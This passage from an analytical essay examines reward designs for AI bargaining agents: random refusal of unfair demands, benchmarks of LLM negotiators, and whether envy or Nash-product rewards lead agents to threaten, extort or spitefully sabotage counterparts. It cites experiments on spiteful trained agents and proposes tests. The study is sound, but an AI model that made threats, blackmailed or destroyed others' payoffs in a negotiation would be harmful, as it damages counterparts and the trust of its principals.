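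In the comments on that post, Stuart Armstrong suggested giving each side what the other considers fair for it, which here means 11 and 12. This is better for both, and it matches the limit of 10 and 4 in the example with deals 2 and 4. But each side's claim then affects only the other side's payoff, so, as another commenter pointed out, an agent loses nothing by making an outrageous claim and has no particular reason to make a modest one. In Yudkowsky's version, each extra demand reduces the payoff of the side that makes it at least a little.

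In an ultimatum game there may be no intermediate deal to accept, but the responder can create the same incentive by refusing at random. Yudkowsky, in *Ultimatum Game* (last updated in 2016), gives a formula for this. With 100 points to divide and a fair share of 50 each, B accepts a demand of more than 50 with probability

(50 / A's demand)^1.01.

If A demands 60, this is just under 5/6, so A expects slightly less than 50. The table shows the averages for larger demands.

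| A demands | Chance B accepts | A's average | B's average | Average lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 60 | 83% | 49.9 | 33.3 | 16.8 |
| 70 | 71% | 49.8 | 21.4 | 28.8 |
| 80 | 62% | 49.8 | 12.4 | 37.8 |
| 90 | 55% | 49.7 | 5.5 | 44.8 |

B would earn more from any one demand by accepting it, but if A knew that B always accepted, A would demand nearly everything. Refusing every unfair demand would also deter A, but then two honest agents would lose the whole surplus whenever their ideas of fairness differed slightly. *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a later account of the rule, adds that A's demand could be an honest mistake.

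The random-refusal rule deliberately gives up some efficiency. According to Yudkowsky, Armstrong had proved that no bargaining solution can always be efficient and also give the other side no incentive to lie about its values. Nobody has derived the rule from more basic principles of rational choice. *Cooperative Oracles* generalises the 2013 idea by giving each player a set of outcomes that it doesn't count as exploitation, but the players still have to supply their own ideas of fairness.

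The last column of the table shows a weakness. A loses only 0.3 points by demanding 90 instead of 50, while B loses more than 44. A careless or spiteful A might not mind. B could refuse more often, but both sides would then lose more from an honest disagreement.

Another weakness appears when some agents accept anything, as a joint-surplus agent does. If A can't tell which agents these are and they make up 1% of its counterparts, demanding 90 earns A an average of 50.1, slightly more than demanding 50. The other agents can fix this by refusing such demands more often, but they then lose more deals. If one counterpart in ten accepts anything, the rest must accept a demand of 90 no more than about 51% of the time.

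People already refuse more often than the formula requires. In one set of experiments that Yudkowsky cites, responders accepted $4 out of $10 in 79% of cases, $3 in 45% and $1 in 20%. A proposer would average $4.74 by offering $4 but only $3.15 by offering $3. People were also far more willing to accept $2 when the rules prevented the proposer from offering more. A penalty based only on the final split, such as the Fehr–Schmidt formula, can't explain that difference, because the split is the same in both cases.

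The developer would probably have to program the rule into a product separately from the reward. In a single deal, accepting 40 points always beats getting nothing, so training an agent on its own payoff won't teach it to refuse. The refusal must also be final. If A can repeat its demand of 60 after each refusal and B draws a new random number each time, B will accept within three tries 99.5% of the time. The counterpart also has to know about the rule in advance, or it has no reason to ask for less.

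The rule also requires B to know what A gains, which is harder when the deal covers more than money. In the four-deal example, suppose B considers deal 3 fair and A insists on deal 2. B should accept with a probability just under 14/20, or 70%. A then averages just under the 14 points it would have got from deal 3, and B averages about 2.8. Their combined total is about a quarter less than under deal 3. If B considers deal 4 fair, it should accept deal 2 only half the time.

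### Ranking the agents that already exist

Developers who can't agree on a training standard may also disagree about which finished agent is best. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (2025), tested nine variants of language models on dividing items that the two sides valued differently. They included agents trained by reinforcement learning and simple fixed strategies for comparison. They then treated the choice of agent as a game and looked for equilibria, in which no player could do better by switching agents.

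They judged the agents by regret, welfare and envy-freeness. Regret is what a principal loses by using an agent other than the best available one, given the agents others are using. Welfare is the two sides' total payoff, and envy-freeness means that neither side would swap items with the other.

These measures can disagree. An agent that accepts any deal avoids deadlock, which is good for welfare, but leaves its principal with high regret. An envy-free deal can still be wasteful. In the game with four books, two hats and a ball, for example, one deal totals 16 and another totals 13, yet both are envy-free.

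In this study, though, OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had both the best balance of welfare and fairness and the lowest exploitability. A model can therefore reach fair results and still protect itself from exploitation. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models, so a ranking based only on games among cooperative models could be misleading. More strategic guidance in the prompt reduced obvious mistakes.

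The models in that study are no longer current, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any fairness reward. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026) covers more than 30 models and over 5,000 games. More capable models created more joint value, but they also took more from weaker counterparts. A ranking by welfare alone would credit them for the added value without accounting for how much they took.

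### Who should choose the standard

Agreeing on a fairness standard before training would prevent the most waste, but the parties would have to agree on how to establish fallbacks as well as on a formula. For some rules, they would also need a common payoff scale. Two agents trained on the Nash product will still aim for different deals if one thinks B's fallback is 0 and the other thinks it is 5.

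Agreement should be easiest among parties that often swap roles. A company that is equally likely to be A or B would average 12 points at deal 2, 11 at deal 3 and 10 at deal 4, so Harsanyi's argument for the sum would also be a good business argument. A small supplier that is always B would get 4 points at deal 2 and would have no such reason to agree.

Publishing each agent's standard would help counterparts distinguish honest disagreement from greed and make random refusal a more effective deterrent. But if principals can choose a standard for each negotiation, A will choose the sum and B will choose the egalitarian rule. Publishing a standard therefore helps only if the principal commits to it before knowing which side it will favour and keeps to it even when it leads to a worse deal for them.

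Language models may not share a standard of fairness, even though they learned from similar text. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviewed fifteen comparisons with human players and found that models were generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to game-theoretic equilibrium than people. That is a helpful starting point, but an agent can be fairer than most people and still not consistently pick the same deal as the fair one from deals 2, 3 and 4.

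For strangers with no prior agreement, the most workable option seems to be an adaptive agent that accepts a short list of fairness standards and refuses other demands at random. It can follow a standard it shares with its counterpart, and it doesn't reward a counterpart for inventing a more favourable one. It still can't replace agreeing on a standard beforehand, because the refusals waste much of the surplus when the two sides' standards are far apart.

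When an agent represents one side, its principal has the strongest claim to choose the standard, because any loss from the choice falls on the principal. The developer can offer several standards and disclose the default. If a standard binds both sides, both principals must consent to it, which they could do directly or by joining a marketplace whose rules include it. Joining is weaker evidence of consent if the marketplace has no competitors or if its operator also trades there.

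## Whether these objectives remove the incentive to threaten

In this section, a threat is an announcement that one party will harm its counterpart, at some loss to itself, unless it gets a better deal. Harm means leaving the counterpart worse off than its fallback. For example, a software supplier could threaten to publish embarrassing details of a customer's past orders unless the customer pays more. Publishing them would hurt the customer, and the supplier would lose the trust of its other clients. A buyer who says it will shop elsewhere isn't making a threat in this sense, because the seller would still have its fallback.

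Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) treated threats as part of bargaining, covering both wage negotiations and the threat of massive retaliation. Each training objective affects three decisions: whether to threaten, whether to carry out the threat if the counterpart refuses, and whether to yield to the counterpart's threats.

Suppose A and B have 100 points to divide and get nothing without a deal. A can spend 10 points to make B lose 40, and threatens to do so unless B lets it have 65, the share predicted by Nash's theory of threats (explained below). The table shows the reward A's agent would earn under each objective.

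| Reward of A's agent | Even split, no threat | B yields, A gets 65 | B refuses, A carries out the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 50 | 65 | −10 |
| Joint surplus | 100 | 100 | −50 |
| Own payoff with a guilt weight of 0.3 | 50 | 56 | −19 |
| Nash product, original fallback | 2,500 | 2,275 | 400 |
| Nash product, fallback after the threat | 2,500 | 5,625 | 0 |

If B refuses and A does nothing, every row scores 0. An own-payoff agent therefore gains if B believes the threat, but has no reason to carry it out in a single encounter. B may realize this and refuse. Over repeated dealings, carrying out a threat can benefit the agent by making its later threats believable. A principal could also make a single threat believable by showing that its agent's program will carry it out automatically, which is easier with software than with a person.

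### Joint surplus

An agent rewarded for joint surplus gains nothing by threatening over how to divide a fixed amount, so two such agents have no reason to threaten each other. The total is 100 whether A gets 50 or 65, and carrying out the threat destroys 50 points.

Against a selfish counterpart, some incentive to threaten remains when the deals have different totals. In the four-deal example, suppose B's agent holds out for deal 4, which has a total of 20. If a threat got B to accept deal 2, which has a total of 24, a joint-surplus agent for A would gain 4 in reward. But carrying out the threat would lower that agent's reward, so B has little reason to believe the threat.

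A joint-surplus agent is vulnerable to threats from others. It accepts any split, as the section on exploitation showed, and a threat gives it a further reason to give in. It also counts the cost to the side making the threat. If A threatens to spend 10 points to make B lose 40, an own-payoff agent for B counts a possible loss of 40, but a joint-surplus agent counts 50. A counterpart could therefore extort such an agent by threatening to hurt only itself. "Give me all 100 points or I'll burn 10 of my own" should work, because handing over the points doesn't change the total, while refusing would reduce it by 10.

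A joint-surplus agent resists a threat only when giving in would lower the total by more than the threatened harm would. Moving from deal 2 to deal 4 lowers the total by 4 points, so the agent would accept deal 4 if refusing were certain to bring harm that lowered the total by more than 4 points. If many principals use joint-surplus agents and some use selfish ones, threats could become more common, because more of the available targets would give in.

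B doesn't have to refuse every time to make threats unprofitable. If B yields with probability q, A expects

65q − 10(1 − q),

which is less than the 50 it could have had from an even split whenever q is below 80%. This extends the random refusal of unfair offers from the previous section, but it is costlier because B sometimes suffers the harm as well as losing the deal. At 80%, B averages 20 points, compared with 35 if it always gave in to this threat. As before, the developer would have to program the refusals separately from the reward.

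### How much harm envy makes worthwhile

Inequity aversion can make harm worth paying for even when it wins no concession. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, an agent that is behind and has an envy weight of α earns (1 + α)x − αy, where x is its own side's payoff and y is the counterpart's. Suppose the agent pays c points to take k points from the counterpart, and the counterpart stays ahead. The payment lowers its reward by (1 + α)c and the damage raises it by αk, so the agent gains if

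k/c > (1 + α)/α.

At α = 0.5 the threshold is 3, so the agent will give up one point to destroy more than three of the other side's. At 0.75, the weight Chawla and colleagues used, the threshold is about 2.3. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5, which would lower the threshold to 1.2 in a two-player game. In their games, a fine took 1 point from the player who imposed it and 50 from the player fined. In a two-sided bargain, an agent with α = 0.5 and no guilt would gain by imposing such a fine whenever it was more than 2 points behind.

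The same calculation explains why an envious agent for B refuses deal 2 but accepts deal 3. With α = 0.5, deal 2 is worth 4 − 0.5 × 16 = −4 to the agent. If it refuses deal 2, B loses 4 points and A loses 20, which is 5 times as much. If it refused deal 3, B would lose 8 points and A would lose 14, only 1.75 times as much.

The formula therefore treats turning down an offer and destroying someone's property as the same kind of act. Most people would distinguish them, because A has no claim to B's cooperation but does have a claim not to be attacked. A developer who wants an agent to resist unfair offers may not realise that the same envy term rewards sabotage.

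Whether an envious agent would carry out a threat depends on what each side gets without a deal. If both would get zero, B has no gap to close and would only lose points by attacking A. But suppose that without a deal A gets 20 and B gets 0, and that B can give up 2 points to destroy 10 of A's. With α = 0.5, doing nothing is worth 0 − 0.5 × 20 = −10 to B's agent, while attacking is worth −2 − 0.5 × 12 = −8. The agent would attack even if it expected no concession, so A has reason to believe its threat and concede. Envy makes threats most believable when the other side would do much better than the envious side without a deal, as when a small supplier threatens a large company.

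Envy also gives some protection against threats, though less than against ordinary low offers. With 100 points to divide, an agent with α = 0.5 refuses any share below 25 if there is no threat. If A can make it lose 40 points while losing only 10 itself, refusing is worth −40 − 0.5 × 30 = −55 to the agent. It would then let A take all 100 points and give up to 2.5 of its own as well, whereas an agent that values only its own payoff would give up to 40.

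Guilt doesn't create a motive to harm, because an agent that is ahead loses reward both from its own costs and from the counterpart's losses. It also makes a successful threat less attractive. In the example at the start of this section, getting 65 points is a gain of 15 without guilt. A guilt weight of 0.3 cuts that gain to 6, and a weight of 0.5 removes it. An agent with guilt but no envy would therefore lack the motive for sabotage, but it would accept any positive share when it was behind.

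### Envy as spite

Hughes and colleagues saw trained agents do harm for no material gain in a small game called Take apples. Two players collected apples in separate rooms, and one room started with twice as many as the other. The poorer player could press a button that removed all the richer player's uncollected apples. Agents rewarded only for their own payoff did not press the button, but envious agents did. The envious agents made no demand beforehand, so they did not threaten the other player, but the result shows that training with an envy term in the reward can produce destructive behaviour.

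Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton examined this kind of motive in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between advanced AI systems. They call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate others' preferences. An agent with an envy term fits that definition because it has this motive whenever it is behind. They worry that spite makes conflict more likely, because a spiteful agent minds its losses from a fight less if the other side loses too.

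Removing envy from the reward may not prevent spite. Macé and colleagues suggest that training an agent only on its own payoff could still produce spite as a commitment device. If counterparts can tell that an agent likes to punish, they may give in to its demands, and the agent then earns more than one that punishes only when doing so raises its payoff. This depends on counterparts noticing the preference, because in the economic models that Macé and colleagues cite, selection doesn't favour a concern for others' payoffs, kind or spiteful, if nobody can observe it.

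They also point out that training may never correct an excessive punishment. If all the agents cooperate because they fear a harsh response, no one triggers it or suffers the losses it would cause. In bargaining, an agent whose threats always worked in training would never have experienced the losses from carrying one out. It might carry out a threat the first time a real counterpart refused.

Other causes of spite seem easier to remove. Selecting agents by their scores relative to rivals rewards them for harming those rivals, so Macé and colleagues recommend selecting on absolute scores. The strictly competitive reward that Liao and colleagues tested is an extreme case of rewarding such harm. An agent trained to imitate people may also copy their taste for revenge, which the developer could reduce by filtering the training examples.

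Another proposal is to give agents some reward for benefiting others. With an envy weight of 0.5, adding a quarter of the counterpart's payoff to the reward raises the harm threshold from 3 to 6. But the agent for B then values deal 2 at −4 + 5 = 1 and accepts it. Adding half the counterpart's payoff removes the motive to harm altogether, and B accepts even deal 1. Refusal and sabotage both come from the envy term, so a developer can't use the weight on the counterpart's payoff to weaken one without weakening the other. It would be better to let the agent refuse any offer and to prohibit harmful acts separately.

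Macé and colleagues acknowledge that a less spiteful AI might get worse offers, but they expect the effect to be small because counterparts may know little about the agent's preferences or may have already settled on their strategy. Macé and colleagues also want agents to be able to punish uncooperative behaviour, which makes spite hard to diagnose. For example, Stastny and colleagues trained tit-for-tat agents that could punish a suspected cheat in the second coin game by waiting and collecting nothing. Someone watching a single game couldn't tell whether the agent wanted to deter cheating or to hurt the cheat.

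### Nash's theory of threats

The Nash product raises a different problem because it depends on the fallback, which threats can change. Nash worked out the consequences in his 1953 paper. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, the record of a 1994 Nobel seminar by Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, describes the theory's assumption that players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats. Nobody can bluff in such a game, since each side must do what it announced.

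In Nash's account of bargaining with threats, each side first chooses what it will do if there is no deal. These choices determine the fallbacks, and the sides then reach the deal that maximizes the Nash product of their gains over those fallbacks. Each side therefore chooses its threat for its effect on the deal, even though neither expects to carry it out. Nash derived this solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation.

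With 100 points to divide and fallbacks of d_A and d_B, A's share is

(100 + d_A − d_B) / 2.

When both fallbacks are 0, each side gets 50. If A can credibly change the fallbacks to −10 for itself and −40 for B, A gets (100 − 10 + 40)/2 = 65 and B gets 35. Each side then gains 75 over its damaged fallback.

In general, a threat that would take c points from A and k points from B if carried out moves (k − c)/2 points from B to A. A therefore gains from any threat that would hurt B more than A. An agent with an envy weight of 0.5 prefers to do harm only once the ratio k/c passes 3, while in Nash's model a threat is worthwhile at any ratio above 1.

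B can threaten too. The split depends only on the difference between the fallbacks, so whatever one side gains from its choice of threat, the other loses. If B can also give up 10 points to make A lose 40, and the losses add up, both fallbacks become −50 and the split returns to 50–50. Neither side has gained anything, but each would now lose 50 points if they failed to agree.

A victim of a threat can even end up with less than if nobody had tried to bargain. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which studies cooperation between agents with no causal contact, gives an example. In its game, each player gets 3 if both do what is best for themselves without a deal. With that outcome as the fallback, Nash's rule gives each player 4. But the second player can threaten an action that would lower its own payoff to 2 and the first player's to −3. Nash's rule then gives the first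 player 2.5 and the second 4.75. The first player accepts less than the 3 it would have had without bargaining because it would now get −3 by refusing.

### When the reward counts threats as progress

These calculations become a training problem if a developer measures gains over the fallback in place when the deal is made. In the example with 100 points, an even split without threats earns a Nash-product reward of 50 × 50 = 2,500. After A's threat, the reward is 75 × 75 = 5,625. After threats by both sides, it is 100 × 100 = 10,000 for the same even split. The agents would learn to earn more by making failure to agree worse, and neither principal would be better off.

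The egalitarian standard, which rewards the smaller gain, has the same weakness. Its reward would rise from 50 to 75 and then to 100. A joint-surplus reward that subtracts the damaged fallbacks would also rise, from 100 to 150 after A's threat, even though the ranking of deals stays the same. The plain sum of payoffs avoids this because it doesn't subtract a fallback.

The remedy is to fix the fallback at what each side would have had without threats. A's successful threat then earns a reward of 65 × 35 = 2,275, less than the 2,500 for an even split, so an agent trained on this reward has no reason to seek more than half. It could still gain by threatening a counterpart that was holding out for more than half, because an even split would raise the product.

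With a fixed fallback, the developer also has to handle outcomes where both sides lose, because two losses multiply to a positive number. If A carries out its threat, the product is (−10) × (−40) = 400, so mutual damage would earn a higher reward than an ordinary failure to agree, which scores 0. Scoring mutual losses as 0 would remove that incentive but leave the agent indifferent between walking away and attacking. A negative score would make it prefer to walk away.

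Holding the fallback fixed stops an agent from being rewarded for its own threats, but it doesn't protect the agent against someone else's. A Nash-product agent has good reason to yield to a threat, because a 35–65 deal still scores 2,275 and a refusal scores 0 or less. Only a policy of refusing can make threats against the agent unprofitable.

### Deciding what would have happened without threats

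In a training game, the designer can write the threat-free fallback into the rules. Outside one, somebody has to decide which actions count as threats. Suppose a supplier says that without a deal it will sell directly to its customer's clients, which would hurt the customer. If the supplier would have done this anyway because it was profitable, the loss belongs in the customer's fallback. If the supplier would lose money on it and announced it only to raise the price, it is a threat. The action may look identical in both cases, and a supplier making a threat has an incentive to claim that it was planning to sell directly anyway.

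One possible test is to ask what each side would do if it knew that its choice couldn't affect the bargaining. In the game above, that gives the outcome in which both sides got 3. But a developer would have to estimate what each side would do in that hypothetical, and several outcomes may pass the test. If neither of two shops wants to be the only one to open on Sundays, both opening and both staying closed could be stable, with different payoffs. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* also finds that when more than two parties bargain, sometimes every deal that leaves everyone at least as well off as a fallback chosen this way gives some subgroup a reason to break away.

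The test also doesn't distinguish harms that society permits from those it doesn't. Workers who strike hurt their employer and lose wages in order to get a better contract. By this section's definition, announcing a strike may be a threat, depending on what the employer's fallback includes. Announcing a lawsuit that would cost more than it could recover may also be a threat. A union's agent that could never mention a strike would represent the union poorly. Blackmail can have the same payoffs as a strike, so the developer has to use judgement about rights, and perhaps the law, to tell them apart.

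Another approach treats the alternatives as limits on a deal without subtracting them from the payoffs. Ray and Vohra (2024) derive a version of Nash's solution in which subgroups of the bargainers can threaten to act on their own. Those threats constrain the solution, but gains are still measured from the original fallback. Their theory concerns subgroups, not extortion between two sides. If a developer applied the idea to the 100-point example, A's threat would only require that B get at least −40 and A at least −10. An even split meets both conditions, so the threat would not change the deal.

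A developer who trains a one-sided agent can use a simpler rule that prohibits particular acts, such as blackmail, sabotage or false reports to a regulator. The agent can still walk away, compete or bring an honest claim. The list will miss some threats, but the developer doesn't have to estimate a threat-free fallback.

### Measuring threats

No published experiment seems to compare how often agents threaten, carry out threats and yield under different training rewards, although a brief search could have missed one. The Take apples game comes closest, but its players couldn't communicate or make demands.

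A suitable experiment would take a bargaining game such as Deal or No Deal and let either player spend c points after a failed negotiation to take k points from the other. Researchers would train the same language model on each reward discussed here, varying k/c from below 1 to about 10. They would test the Nash-product reward both with the original fallback payoffs and with payoffs that change after a threat. They would also vary the fallback payoffs themselves, because an envious agent has a motive to attack only when failing to reach a deal leaves it with less than the other player.

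Each trained agent would then face counterparts that never yield, counterparts that always yield and counterparts committed to making threats. Games against the first group would show whether the agent carries out its threats or bluffs, and games against the last would show how much it concedes when threatened. In some games the agent would have to carry out any threat it announced, as in Nash's model, while in others it could back down. To separate spite from deterrence, the researchers could offer the harmful move in a final round, after telling both players that they will never meet again and that nobody else will learn what happened. An agent that still gives up some of its own payoff to harm the other player can't be trying to deter anyone, unless it doesn't believe what it was told or is applying a habit from games where punishment was to its advantage.

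In theory, joint-surplus agents should never threaten over a fixed total and should nearly always yield. Agents with an envy weight of 0.5 should start attacking richer counterparts when the ratio passes 3. Agents trained on the Nash product with a moving fallback should threaten as soon as the announcement binds them, even when the threat leaves the split unchanged. Language models may depart from these predictions because they are trained on text containing many human threats before they receive any bargaining reward. An experiment would therefore need to run the same games with the model before bargaining training, for comparison.
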